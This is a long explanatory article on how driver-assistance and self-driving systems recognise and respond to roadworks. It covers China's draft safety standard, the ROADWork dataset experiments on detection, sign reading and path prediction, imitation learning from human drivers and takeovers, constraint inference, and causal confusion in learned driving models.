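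The ministry wanted most of the track tests run at the highest speed the driver can set, typically 120 km/h on an expressway. A manufacturer whose system copes only at lower speeds would have to improve it or lower that maximum. But each test needs only one run, so a system that failed at one closure in three would still pass two times out of three. The draft also requires at least 72 hours of driving on public roads for each of two road categories, but depending on the route, the car may not meet any roadworks in that time.

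The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's draft, *智能网联汽车 组合驾驶辅助系统安全要求* (2025), also covers what the car should do once it has recognised the cones. A system steering around an obstacle normally may not cross a solid lane line, but it may do so in response to roadworks and their cones or signs, or to a person directing traffic. It may also enter an oncoming lane if it has the space and time to get back. These exceptions allow the software to follow cones that conflict with the lane markings.

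The draft requires manufacturers to state how roadworks fit within the conditions their system can handle. The system should alert the driver before it leaves those conditions, and its design must allow enough reaction time for the driver to intervene safely, though the clause doesn't specify how many seconds. The drafters also accept that a system may be unable to detect some of its own limits, in which case the manufacturer must explain why it remains safe. For a closed lane at expressway speed, the manufacturer would have to account for the 139 metres an average driver needs.

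The rules on attention are more exact. If the driver looks away from the road, the system must issue a first alert within five seconds and a stronger one within three more. Within another five, it must order her to take control, and if she doesn't respond, it must start bringing the car to a stop within ten seconds of that order. A driver who only takes her hands off the wheel gets a first alert within five seconds, or ten if the system can tell that her eyes are on the road.

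The ministry announced the approved version on 2 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Li, *National Standard for Combined Driver Assistance Systems Released*, 2026). Its details may differ from the draft. Driverless cars come under a separate standard that applies from 1 July 2027 (Internet Info Agency, *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems*, 2026).

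The draft's attention rules would reduce long lapses, but a short lapse can still lead to a crash. A car at 116 km/h travels 161 metres in the five seconds before the first alert is due, which is probably farther than the SU7 travelled between its obstacle alert and the barrier.

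## Can vision models recognise a work zone? The ROADWork experiments

Xiaomi's log does not show how early the SU7's cameras detected the barriers, but universities have published tests of this ability in other systems. Some of the most detailed come from Carnegie Mellon University, where Ghosh and colleagues built ROADWork, a collection of labelled images and videos of American roadworks. They measured how well models could find the equipment, read the signs, describe the scene and predict where a human driver went next.

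### Building the collection

Existing datasets contained few work zones. In nuScenes, 19 of the 1,000 scenes are work-zone sequences. The team estimates that two larger image collections, BDD100K and Mapillary, together hold fewer than 1,000 pictures of roadworks.

The team drove around Pittsburgh and took 2,338 photographs with a phone. For other cities, they used 45 million frames of road-inspection video that Michelin had released. Two detectors, set to flag even weak matches, picked out about 100,000 candidate frames, and people chose 5,078 of these. The photographs and video frames together made 7,416 images from 18 US cities, which most of the experiments use. Later additions brought the total to 9,650.

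Annotators outlined 15 kinds of object, including cones, drums, arrow boards, workers and police cars. They also labelled the wording and graphics on 8,242 signs. One person wrote all the scene descriptions in a fixed vocabulary, recording where each object stood and what it blocked.

Software traced the driven paths automatically from 30-second videos. It compared successive frames to work out where the phone had been at each moment, then projected those positions onto the road surface. This produced 129,017 images, each with the path the driver took next.

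### Finding the equipment

An open-vocabulary detector searches an image for objects that match a word or phrase, including kinds of object it has never seen labelled examples of. If such detectors worked on roadworks, nobody would need to outline thousands of cones. Ghosh and colleagues compared three models of this general type with two conventional detectors they trained on ROADWork.

They scored the models by average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 100, rewards finding objects and penalises false finds. A find counts only if the model's outline overlaps the one a person drew by enough, where

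overlap = area inside both outlines / area inside either outline

The final score averages the results for ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. A model that found every cone but drew loose outlines would lose points, so an AP of 39 does not mean a model found 39 per cent of the objects.

| Model | Year | Trained on ROADWork | AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMG-LLaVA | 2024 | No | 0.2 |
| OpenSeeD | 2023 | No | 2.9 |
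| Detic | 2022 | No | 4.2 |
| Mask R-CNN | 2017 | Yes | 29.9 |
| Mask DINO | 2023 | Yes | 36.4 |
| Mask DINO, with extra video frames | 2023 | Yes | 39.0 |

The oldest design in the table, when trained on work-zone images, scored much higher than the newest design without that training. The extra video frames in the last row took little work to label, because a tracking model carried each hand-drawn outline through the next 60 frames.

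The low scores may partly reflect unfamiliar terms. Few captions on the internet contain a phrase like "temporary traffic control message board", so a model might pick out the object without connecting it to the name. Training on ROADWork raised the score of Grounding DINO, another open-vocabulary detector, from 6.6 to 37.9 (measured with boxes instead of outlines). Its score on Cityscapes, a set of ordinary street scenes, stayed almost the same at 34.4.

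Distant cones are a bigger problem for a car. The best model in the table scored 55.0 on large objects and 22.1 on small ones, which by convention cover less than 32 × 32 pixels. In an image 1,920 pixels wide that spans 50 degrees, roughly the phones' field of view, a 28-inch freeway cone would be 32 pixels tall at about 46 metres. Because a cone is narrower than it is tall, it would count as small even closer than that. A car at 65 mph covers 46 metres in 1.6 seconds. When it reaches the first of the 13 cones in the freeway taper, ten of the other twelve are more than 46 metres away.

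Detection on ROADWork has improved somewhat since. In *WorkIng*, which introduces a dataset of real and simulated highway work zones, Xie, Rößle and colleagues (2026) retrained Mask DINO on ROADWork and got a score of 38.0. Adding simulated images to the training data raised the score to 43.2. The 5.1-point gain is a little odd, because the score rose by only 4.0 and 2.3 points at the two overlap thresholds the paper lists separately, 0.5 and 0.75, and fell from 51.3 to 47.5 for large objects. It would be worth having another team repeat the result.

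Xie and colleagues reprinted the original study's scores for open-vocabulary models and did not test newer ones. The models in that study are now two to four years old, and current ones may do better.

### From equipment to a work zone

A useful detector should also find roadworks that nobody has labelled. Ghosh and colleagues searched for them in BDD100K and Mapillary, counting an image as a work zone if the detector found at least three roadwork objects, of at least two kinds, that together filled at least 10 per cent of the picture.

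This rule found 411 work-zone images in BDD100K when used with Mask R-CNN trained on ROADWork. Its precision was 84.9 per cent, so about 15 in every 100 images it picked were wrong. With Detic, it found 32 images at a precision of 52.4 per cent. In Mapillary, which covers many countries, the trained detector found 558, compared with Detic's 125, and some of them were in Europe and Asia. The team did not report how many work zones both detectors missed. Counting them would require someone to look through every image.

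The rule is a sensible way to search an archive, but a car could not rely on it. A taper of 13 identical cones with no sign in view fails the test because cones are only one kind of object. The cones also cover too little of the image. In the 1,920-pixel-wide image above, assumed to be 1,080 pixels high, a freeway cone ten metres away fills about half a per cent of the picture, and the dozen behind it add very little. However, a contractor's yard with a parked digger and a stack of drums could pass.

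ROADWork's labels show why counting objects is not enough to identify an active work zone. About 80 per cent of the images are labelled as active work zones, so a program that called every scene active would be right about as often, without having learned when a cone marks an active work zone. The remaining images are the hard cases, such as a cone in a car park.

Another tag, closer to what a planner needs, records whether the work fully blocks the road, partly blocks it, shifts the lanes or changes nothing. The published experiments do not test whether a model can predict either tag, so they show how well software finds cones but not how well it can tell which cones close a lane.

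### Reading the signs

Ghosh and colleagues tested three programs on reading the text of temporary signs. Glass (2022) is a specialised program for finding and reading text in photographs. The other two, OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025), are general models.

One score measures how close the reading is to the true text. It equals 100 per cent minus the percentage of characters that need changing. In one image, Glass read "Keep Right" as "Keep Bight". One of the ten characters, counting the space, is wrong, so the similarity is 90 per cent, although only one of the two words is correct.

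| Program | Similarity | Words read correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22.7% | 4.5% |
| GPT-4o | 40.3% | 11.9% |
| Glass | 65.4% | 56.0% |
| Glass, on enlarged cut-outs of signs | 79.6% | 59.6% |

For the last row, the team first ran their roadwork detector, cut out each sign it found and enlarged the cut-out three times. This helped most with small, distant signs, where the share of words read correctly rose from 13.2 to 32.3 per cent. Glass still got about two in three words wrong on these signs, which are the ones a fast car would most need to read early.

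The general models probably read the signs better than they scored. Gemini returned 94 per cent of the characters on the signs, more than any other program, but only about 15 per cent of the characters it returned were on the signs. Ghosh and colleagues explain that these models could not locate the text accurately. They may have read the signs correctly but also returned other text in the street, such as the names on shop fronts. A car still has to know which words are instructions. The cut-outs might have fixed much of this problem, but the team tried them only with Glass. Both companies have since released stronger models, so the scores are best treated as a record of mid-2025.

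With some signs, a car has to read the words and also judge whether they apply to it. One in the collection is a notice that a Burger King is closed during construction, which matters only to a car going there. Others are meant for pedestrians or delivery drivers.

The *Supplemental Material for ROADWork* (Ghosh, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) also cites two customers' videos of a commercial self-driving car. In one, the car missed a detour sign with a left arrow. In the other, it kept to its planned path although an arrow board directed traffic to the right. The researchers think the car failed to recognise the sign or board in both cases, and that in the second it therefore also misunderstood the situation. They based this on the videos alone, and acknowledge that detailed failure reports are unavailable.

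### The worker with the paddle

In the sequence where a worker turns a paddle from STOP to SLOW, even a perfect object detector would help little. It would list a worker and a temporary sign both before and after the change, so a planner that received only this list could not tell whether to wait or drive on.

The published scene descriptions, which a trained model generated at several points in the sequence, have the same gap. They mention a worker, a sign, a fence and work vehicles, but never the word on the paddle. Only the text reader detects the change, and it relies on a single short word on a sign that appears small until the car is close.

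The flagger also has to beckon before a waiting car may go. Ghosh and colleagues say a system must observe human intent, but their tests of fine detail cover only signs, so it is still unclear how well a model would recognise a beckoning hand.

### Describing the scene, and inventing parts of it

A vision-language model learns from images and text together and can describe a picture in sentences. Such a description could in principle supply what an object list lacks, namely how the objects relate to each other and to the road. The team tested this mainly with LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023. (Others have since tested vision-language models on ROADWork as planners, which is a harder task.)

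The main metric here is SPICE, which breaks a description into objects, their properties and their relations, and compares these with a human's description. LLaVA scored 9.9 without special training, and its sentences were often irrelevant or untrue. It scored 42.7 after training on ROADWork.

The trained model's descriptions were less wordy, but they included things that were not there. The model had probably learned that such descriptions tend to mention a work vehicle on the left or a barrier on the right, and produced such phrases even when they did not match the picture. In a car, an invented worker could cause a needless stop, and an invented lane shift could be much worse.

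To reduce this, the researchers ran a separate detector and added its list of objects, with their positions and confidence levels, to the model's instructions. SPICE rose to 46.6 and the inventions became less common, though the model still left out some objects and relations. SPICE reached 49.9 when humans made the list, so better detection would help a little more. After the same training, a model nearly five times as large did only slightly better than the small one on a related score.

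The jump from 9.9 to 42.7 may overstate how much the model learned about roadworks. A single annotator wrote every reference description in a terse, standard style, and a model that writes differently loses points even if it is right. After training on ROADWork, LLaVA also scored higher at captioning everyday photographs, rising from 4.7 to 12.6 on one measure, and the team's analysis suggested that it had picked up a terser style. The smaller gain from adding the object list is better evidence, because the model had already learned the style by then.

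### Predicting the path

The last experiment comes closest to driving. Ghosh and colleagues divided each recorded path into 20 points. They gave the image and the first five points to YNet, a path-prediction model from 2021. The model then predicted the last point (the goal) and the 14 in between.

The researchers trained two versions on the same driven paths. Both relied on a network that labels each part of the image. One labelling network had learned from ROADWork and the other from Cityscapes, which they say contains no work-zone objects. The difference between the two versions' results therefore shows how much recognising work-zone equipment helps.

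The score is the share of predictions that fall within a given angle of the true point, measured from the camera. With the limit set at half a degree, the version with ordinary labels scored 43.7 per cent for goals and the version with roadwork labels scored 53.6. On sharply curving paths, the figures were 31.2 and 38.4. So recognising cones helps a model predict where to go, but the model that could not label them still scored about four-fifths as high, presumably by using the first five points, the shape of the road and the other traffic.

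Half a degree is a strict standard. At 100 metres it allows a sideways error of about 0.9 metres. Two degrees allows 3.5 metres, almost the width of a lane, and about one goal in seven was off by more than that even with the roadwork labels. (The angle also includes errors up and down the image, so not all of these goals were in the wrong lane.)

The model's failures are more informative than its averages. In some scenes it chose the vehicle in front as its goal, regardless of the rest of the layout. In one sequence it picked a plausible goal but drew a path that would have hit the work-zone objects, and corrected the path only when the car was closer. It had also learned to use free space, which works well on most roads but is dangerous beside a closed freeway lane where the asphalt is clear.

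All of these tests are open-loop, meaning they compare predictions with a recording. The human driver had already chosen the correct way into the work zone, and the predictions could not take the car off course.

Xie and colleagues argue that positions recovered from a single moving camera have no reliable scale, and that ROADWork's paths are therefore a poor basis for precise tests of planning. This matters less for this score because it measures an angle, which does not depend on scale. The Carnegie Mellon team also say they aligned their reconstructions with Google Street View images, whose positions are known accurately.

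### New cities, cameras and countries

The detection scores so far come from detectors trained and tested on images from the same collection. Ghosh and colleagues also trained a detector on images from Pittsburgh alone and tested it on all 18 cities, then added the other cities to the training data one at a time. Adding the first city raised the score by 1.4 points, and adding all of them raised it by 7.4.

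Some of that gain may come from having more images of any kind. But a second experiment suggests that local equipment matters too. The team gave a detector labelled images from Pittsburgh and unlabelled ones from elsewhere, using a method designed to adapt to new places. Compared with a detector that had labels for every city, it scored 5.4 points lower on cones and 20.7 lower on vertical panels, which are upright striped boards. (These scores use only the 0.5 overlap threshold.)

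The later additions to ROADWork allow a wider comparison. Mask DINO, trained on the original images, scored as follows on images from other sources.

| Test images | AP |
|---|---|
| Original collection | 36.4 to 39.0 |
| Pittsburgh by car, including rain, fog, snow and night | 38.0 |
| Pittsburgh, side cameras of a bus | 32.6 |
| Rural roads and highways in several states | 30.1 |
| Pittsburgh, front camera of a bus | 29.4 |
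| BDD100K | 29.1 |
| Mapillary, worldwide | 21.6 |

Switching to a different camera in the same city lowered the score about as much as moving to rural roads. Bad weather seems to have mattered less, but the second row is based on only 157 images. Nearly all of the original collection was recorded in daytime and fair weather, so it offers little evidence about night-time closures like the one near Tongling.

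The last two rows probably overstate the model's performance. A detector trained on ROADWork found the images, so they exclude any work zone it failed to recognise. The original collection has a similar bias, because a cone detector helped choose the candidates. It probably contains few closures without cones, such as a moving closure marked only by an arrow board on a truck.

German roadworks use different equipment. In *Deep Neural Network Based Roadwork Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Wullrich, Steinke and Goehring (2026) adapted ROADWork for a research car in Berlin. They discarded most of its categories because the objects either did not mark the edge of the work or did not match German standards. They trained a fast detector, YOLO11m, on what remained and then on 2,000 images from Berlin. Cones made up 68 per cent of the labelled objects in the American data, but only 89 of more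 than 10,500 in the Berlin images. German crews mostly mark roadworks with barriers and vertical panels and keep cones for short-lived incidents. A similar-looking cone therefore suggests something slightly different to a driver in Berlin than to one in Pittsburgh.

An early version of the Berlin detector raised too many false alarms, which could make a car brake unnecessarily. Wullrich and colleagues collected more than 3,200 problematic frames from about 20 hours of driving and added them to the training data as examples of scenes without roadworks. False alarms fell by over 80 per cent and missed objects by a quarter. The final model found about 90 per cent of the objects, averaged across the categories, but still raised some false alarms, so the team had it ignore any detection with a confidence below 0.7 (0.75 for barriers). Almost every remaining detection was correct, but the share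 of barriers it found dropped to about 75 per cent.

Most of the misses were distant objects that the car would detect as it got closer. That is acceptable in a city, because the system tracks objects up to 50 metres away and a car at 50 km/h needs only about 12 metres to stop under full braking. At the SU7's 116 km/h, it would need 65 metres, which is beyond the tracking range.

Detectors trained only on general driving do much worse in a work zone than detectors trained on data from that site. Xie and colleagues tested this on a German motorway. By day, a camera-only detector scored 37 out of 100 after training on images from the same stretch of roadworks, and 11 after training only on general driving. With laser measurements, the scores were 76 and 45.

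Rules written for one country can also fail in another. The Berlin system groups vertical panels into a single work zone if they are no more than 12 metres apart, because the usual German spacing is 10 metres. Devices on an American freeway taper can be 65 feet (about 20 metres) apart. If the system applied the same rule to a taper of 13 devices, it could detect every device correctly and still record 13 separate work zones with open road between them.

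## Learning what cones mean by watching human drivers

The Berlin system relies on a hand-written rule about cone spacing. Human drivers can handle both German and American spacing, and cars can record what they do. Nearly all drivers stay out of coned-off lanes, so a fleet's recordings hold a lot of evidence about what cones mean, even without labels. But the recordings show only what drivers did, and several rules can explain the same driving.

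### Copying a driver, and drifting off the path

The simplest kind of imitation learning, called behavioural cloning, trains a network to match the driver's action, such as the steering angle, in each recorded scene. Engineers then check the network on recordings it wasn't trained on. If its errors are small, they let it drive.

Once the network is driving, its own actions determine what it encounters next. If it steers slightly too close to the cones, it ends up in a situation the human driver never got into. It is more likely to make another mistake there, which leads to an even less familiar situation.

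*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) works out how many mistakes this can cause. Let ε be the probability that the network makes a mistake in a scene from the driver's recordings, and T the number of decisions in a trip. If mistakes had no effect on later scenes, the expected number of mistakes would be T × ε. Because mistakes do affect later scenes, the expected number can grow in proportion to T² × ε. To see why, suppose that after one mistake every later decision is wrong too. A mistake at decision t then makes the remaining T − t decisions wrong, and adding up ε × (T − t) over the trip gives about T²ε / 2.

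A car that makes ten decisions a second makes about 80 while it passes the 65 mph taper. With ε = 0.001, it would make an average of 0.08 mistakes per taper if one mistake didn't make others more likely. If it never recovered from the first mistake, the average would be about 3.2, or 40 times as many.

Human drivers rarely stray into a closed lane, so the recordings contain almost no examples of how to get out of one. A model that enters one will act as it learned to in the most similar scenes it trained on, which are probably ordinary open lanes. That would produce the acceleration Elliot Slade described in his Waymo, although the company has not said whether its planner works this way.

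Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), collects the missing examples. An expert drives first, and a model trains on the recording. Then the model drives, and the expert supplies the right action for each scene the model encounters. A new model trains on these examples and all the earlier ones, and the cycle repeats.

Researchers tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game in which the kart can fall off a track that floats in space. A model that copied a person's laps did not improve with more laps, because the laps were nearly identical and included few recoveries from mistakes. With DAgger, which added about 1,000 examples per round, the kart almost never fell off after five rounds and never did after 15. In Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so the copying model often got stuck right up against one, and more recordings of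 the expert didn't help. Extra hours of careful driving past cones could well fail to improve a driving model for the same reason.

The method limits the effect of mistakes because the model learns how to recover from them. If the expert could get back on course so quickly that one wrong action adds at most u mistakes to the total, the expected number of extra mistakes is at most u × T × ε, where ε is now the error rate in the scenes the model itself gets into. In the taper example, with ε still at 0.001 and u equal to five, the limit is 0.4 extra mistakes.

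### Corrections from real drivers

No company could safely run DAgger this way on a public freeway, because the car would have to drive into closed lanes to collect the scenes. Some researchers use simulators instead. In *TakeAD* (2025), a rule-based program runs alongside the model and takes control for two seconds when, for example, it detects a coming collision. The model later trains on the program's actions. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) adds written labels for the moments before such a takeover, when there is no expert action to copy.

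Drivers correct driver-assistance systems every day by taking over when something goes wrong. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used 11,162 of these takeovers from production vehicles in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Each record covers 30 seconds before and 30 seconds after the takeover. Navigation, lane changes and obstacle avoidance account for more than 90% of the problems in the raw logs.

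A model that simply copies takeovers learns poorly from them, because some drivers step in when the car's plan was fine and others wait too long, which the model then learns to do as well. Ren and colleagues therefore created alternatives to the recorded path for the six seconds before each takeover. Some move the driver's correction 0.5 to 2.5 seconds earlier, and others are variations on the model's own plans. A second network scores the alternatives, and the best one replaces the recorded path only if its score is clearly higher. In a sample, this happened for about a third of the examples.

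They tested the results in a closed-loop simulator, using scenes rebuilt from other takeovers. The simulator updated the camera and laser views as the model moved, but the surrounding traffic repeated its recorded movements.

| Model | Success in all 587 scenes | Passing an obstacle with oncoming traffic |
|---|---|---|
| As deployed | 70.9% | 40.8% |
| Copies the takeovers as recorded | 75.3% | 38.8% |
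| Learns from the adjusted takeovers | 81.6% | 51.0% |

The last column is the closest to roadworks but provides the weakest evidence. Its percentages correspond to 20, 19 and 25 successes in 49 scenes, so the improvement amounts to five scenes and may be partly luck. Plain copying brought no improvement. The checks that Ren and colleagues list cover collisions with road users, fixed obstacles and kerbs, and a car that drove between two cones into an empty closed lane would pass all of them.

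A closure that the driver doesn't notice also produces no takeover. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of machines that learn to act in the physical world, warns that fewer interventions do not necessarily mean improvement if failures have increased. Drivers who had stopped paying attention, for example, would rarely take over.

### A rule inferred from what drivers never do

A model that copies drivers may behave well around cones without containing a rule that an engineer could read, such as "this lane is closed". *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) describes a way to infer such a rule from the routes that people would be expected to take but don't.

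The method starts with a model of where people would go if nothing were forbidden. Each route has a reward R, which is higher if the route is short and easy. People tend to pick better routes but don't always pick the best:

P(route) = e^R(route) / Z

Z is the sum of e^R over every possible route, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Now let C be a constraint that forbids some routes. Those routes drop out of the sum, so Z shrinks to Z(C) and each route that remains becomes more probable. If N drivers choose independently and all of them obey,

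P(recorded routes | C) = (product of e^R over the N routes) / Z(C)^N

If even one driver took a forbidden route, the probability is zero. The rewards in the numerator don't depend on C, so the most likely constraint is the one with the smallest Z(C) among those that allow every route somebody drove. This means the best explanation is the ban that removes the most routes people would otherwise have taken, while still allowing every route they did take.

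Suppose a gap in a row of cones leads into an empty lane, and 30 per cent of the equally good routes go through it. If the lane is open and drivers choose among those routes at random, each driver has a 70 per cent chance of avoiding the gap, and the chance that ten independent drivers all avoid it is 0.7^10, or about 2.8 per cent. If the lane is closed and everyone obeys, all ten will avoid it. Seeing ten drivers stay out is therefore evidence of a closure, because it is about 35 times as likely if the lane is closed as if it is open.

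That isn't yet the probability that the lane is closed, which also depends on how common closures are. Scobee and Sastry treat all constraints as equally likely in advance, but most lanes are open, so 1 per cent is a more sensible starting point here. Then

odds of a closure = (0.01 / 0.99) × 35.4 ≈ 0.36

probability of a closure = 0.36 / 1.36 ≈ 0.26

With 20 drivers, the evidence favours a closure by about 1,250 to 1, and the probability rises to about 93 per cent.

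### Cars that follow one another

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each driver chose independently. Scobee and Sastry assume this, as does *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which builds on their method. In traffic, though, many drivers just follow the car ahead.

Suppose each driver after the first copies the car in front with probability 0.8 and otherwise chooses independently. If the lane is open and the car in front has avoided the gap, the next one avoids it with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.94. The probability that all ten avoid it is then 0.7 × 0.94^9, or about 0.40, compared with 0.028 if every driver chose independently.

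| Cars that avoided the gap | Probability of a closure, independent drivers | Probability of a closure, drivers who mostly follow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 5 | 5.7% | 1.8% |
| 10 | 26% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 93% | 4.5% |

It would take about 110 of these followers to reach 93 per cent. Ten cars that arrive minutes apart at night are better evidence than 50 in a steady stream. Software that counted every car as independent evidence would become far too confident.

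The 30 per cent figure also needs a source. Scobee and Sastry suggest learning people's preferences from a time before the change, which on a road could be yesterday's traffic. If 30 per cent of yesterday's cars used a lane and none of today's first 20 did, a closure is a likely explanation.

They tried this with 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor. They first learned a preference for short routes from people crossing the empty space, then divided the floor into one-foot squares and inferred which squares were forbidden. The method found the obstacle in the middle but missed part of it, and wrongly marked three squares outside it as forbidden.

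Without some limit, there would be many more such errors, because the constraint that best fits the driving data forbids everything the drivers didn't happen to do, including driving 20 centimetres further left. Scobee and Sastry add one small constraint at a time and stop when the next barely improves the fit. The formula in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead subtracts a penalty that grows with the size of the forbidden set.

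Roadworks pose a further problem because some vehicles are supposed to enter them. Under the original formula, a single lorry delivering asphalt through the gap would reduce the probability of a closure to zero. Scobee and Sastry left this for future work, but a small allowance for exceptions makes a large difference. If the formula assumes that 2 per cent of vehicles enter a closed lane, one entry among 20 independent vehicles still favours a closure by about 40 to 1, and the probability of a closure is about 29 per cent.

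A correctly inferred rule that forbids particular squares on the map keeps cars out of one closed lane but doesn't help them at the next work zone. Scobee and Sastry's method can also forbid any place with a certain feature, such as being behind a row of cones. That rule applies even on roads that no car in the fleet has visited. To learn it, the software needs recordings from many sites and a perception system that can already group cones into rows.

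### When two rules predict the same driving

Suppose one model has learned that cones are obstacles, and another has learned that a row of cones closes the lane behind it. Both steer around every cone, and they predict the same driving unless a gap between cones is wide enough for the car to enter. Recordings of narrower gaps therefore can't show which rule a model has learned, no matter how many there are.

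How wide is wide enough depends on speed. A car that crosses a straight row of cones without touching any has to move sideways by its own width within one gap:

sideways speed = forward speed × car width / gap

At 65 mph, or about 95 feet a second, a car six feet wide would have to move sideways at 19 feet a second to pass between cones 30 feet apart. That is a violent swerve, so drivers' avoidance of it is almost no evidence of whether the lane is closed. Where the cones are 130 feet apart, as they may be past a freeway taper, the car needs to move sideways at only 4.4 feet a second. Any driver could do that, since an ordinary lane change of 12 feet in four seconds averages 3 feet a second and is faster in the middle.

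In the worked example, fewer of the good routes go through a narrower gap. If the share is 2 per cent instead of 30, about 350 independent drivers have to avoid the gap before the probability that it is closed reaches 93 per cent. In an extreme case, a simulated grid, Scobee and Sastry's method never identified a real ban on one diagonal move, because hardly anyone would have made that move anyway.

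The most useful recordings show drivers staying out of a coned-off lane that would have been easy and tempting to enter, such as an empty lane beside a slow queue. A wish to avoid hitting cones can't explain why a driver would wait there for ten minutes instead of using the empty lane. Without enough examples like this, a model can match human drivers at every closure in its training data and still enter a closed lane through a wide gap between cones. Waymo's cars did this in May 2026, though the cause may have been different.

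Researchers have to test a model in scenes where the possible rules would lead to different actions to find out which one it has learned. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) presents 100 pairs of routes in the CARLA simulator. Both routes in a pair have the same road and traffic, but one contains a kind of situation the models trained on, and the other changes one thing about that situation. Across seven learned models, the success rate fell by an average of 22.8 per cent on the changed routes. A rule-based program with full access to the simulator's data completed 95 per cent of the changed routes, so nearly all were solvable.

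One of the models, PlanT 2.0, receives the exact position of every object from the simulator, so it can't fail to detect a cone. In one set of construction scenes, it scored 100 out of 100 on a measure that combines success with driving quality. When Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the cones but left the large warning sign blocking the lane, it scored 0. It also swerved around two things that weren't in its way, a construction site in the next lane and a mailbox on the centre line.

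PlanT 2.0 seems to have learned something closer to "small objects in this arrangement mean change lanes" than to "cones are obstacles" or "cones close a lane". This rule worked on the training roads because the arrangement always came with a blocked lane. Another model, TransFuser++, depended on the sign instead, and its score fell from 33 to 0 when the sign was gone.

These drastic drops are based on only 100 pairs across 17 kinds of scenario, or about six pairs for each. The blockages that Gerstenecker and colleagues describe are also physical obstacles, such as trucks and hay bales, so a model could do well on them and still enter an otherwise clear lane closed only by cones.

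### Learning from the wrong cue

A driver who merges at a closure is usually following another car that does the same. A model could learn to merge because of the cones or because of that car, and either rule would fit the recordings. In the ROADWork experiments, the path-prediction model sometimes chose the vehicle ahead as its goal regardless of the layout.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, studied this kind of error. Their example is a camera that records both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking almost perfectly, so a network can achieve low error by braking only when the light is on. On the road, the light stays off until the network brakes, and the network doesn't brake until the light comes on. A network with the dashboard hidden from it has less information but drives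 better, because it has to respond to the pedestrian.

If a merging car was ahead in 95 of 100 recorded passes of a closed lane, a model that only follows the car in front will be right in those 95. Only the other five recordings train it to respond to the cones, and some of those may differ in other ways. The model will then fail when it reaches a closure at night with no car ahead, or when the vehicle ahead is a works truck turning into the site.

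To measure the effect, de Haan and colleagues trained pairs of identical networks on the same demonstrations of two simple control tasks and three Atari games. One network in each pair also received the expert's previous action, which in the games appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. That network needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the other, or never did. In Pong, it predicted the expert's moves better than the other network on recordings not used in training, but scored lower when it played.

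They found the same pattern in another team's experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A driving model that received the car's past positions made fewer errors on recordings than one that didn't, so it would have scored better on an open-loop test. But when the two models drove, the one with past positions needed more than twice as many interventions (2.9 against 1.3) and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4), though the collision counts varied widely between runs.

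This makes memory tricky to add. A car needs some record of the past to keep obeying an officer who is now hidden behind a truck, but if that record includes the car's own recent speed, a network can most easily learn to carry on as before. A safer design might store the officer's order but not the car's own motion.

De Haan and colleagues solve this by experiment. They train one network that can work with any subset of its inputs, then try different subsets to find which inputs matter. Because n inputs have 2^n subsets, the method estimates the value of each input separately instead of trying every subset. The researchers can either run the network with different subsets and compare the total rewards, or ask an expert about the scenes where the subsets lead to the most different actions. In the two control tasks, a few tens of trial runs were enough to identify the right inputs. Asking an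 expert did not work in the Atari games.

Engineers could test whether a model is responding to the cones or to the car ahead by changing one thing at a time in a simulated scene. If the model still merges when they remove the lead car, but stays in its lane when they remove the cones, it is probably responding to the cones. In training, they could also give extra weight to real-road recordings in which the driver reached the roadworks with no car ahead to follow.

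De Haan and colleagues tested their solution only in simple settings, and some later work was also small in scale or addressed a narrower problem. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals only with models that copy the previous action, so its method can work from recordings alone. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) varies the starting conditions to find inputs the model should ignore, and demonstrates the method on balancing a pole and moving a simulated arm.

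Misleading cues remained a problem in 2026. SimLingo, one of the models in *Fail2Drive*, can generate text describing its driving. When it came up behind pedestrians walking in its lane, the text often described following a car or cyclist that wasn't there, and SimLingo hit someone in 87 per cent of those runs.

### Knowing that a scene is unfamiliar

A model that has learned the wrong rule would do less harm if it could detect that its training doesn't cover the road ahead. Filos, Tigas and colleagues ran an early test of this in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (2020). They trained models in one CARLA town and tested them on CARNOVEL, their set of scenes that included roundabouts, hills, turns at odd angles and a busy town, but none about cones.

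The method trains several networks, each starting from different weights and learning from a different random sample of the same recordings. Each network scores a planned path by the logarithm of the estimated likelihood that an expert would drive it. The scores should differ more in unfamiliar scenes than in familiar ones, so the method uses their variance to measure uncertainty.

The planner can combine the scores by taking the average or the lowest. Suppose three networks score two paths near a coned-off lane (the numbers are invented, and higher is better). Driving straight on gets −1, −1 and −6, and merging gets −3 from all three. If the planner uses the average, it drives straight on, because about −2.7 is higher than −3. If it uses the lowest score, it merges, because −3 is higher than −6. The −6 means that one network rates driving straight on as very unlike what an expert would do.

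| Unfamiliar scene | Runs | Single network | Average score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns at odd angles | 70 | 74% | 84% | 87% |
| Hills | 40 | 70% | 98% | 88% |
| Busy town | 110 | 47% | 65% | 63% |
| Roundabouts | 50 | 20% | 38% | 42% |

The percentages show the share of runs that reached the destination without an infraction. Using several networks helped everywhere, but the car still failed more than half of the roundabout runs, whichever way the networks' scores were combined. An older camera-based model completed only 8 per cent of the roundabout runs, even though it had solved almost all of CARLA's standard challenge. That challenge let models train on the same kinds of scenario they were tested on.

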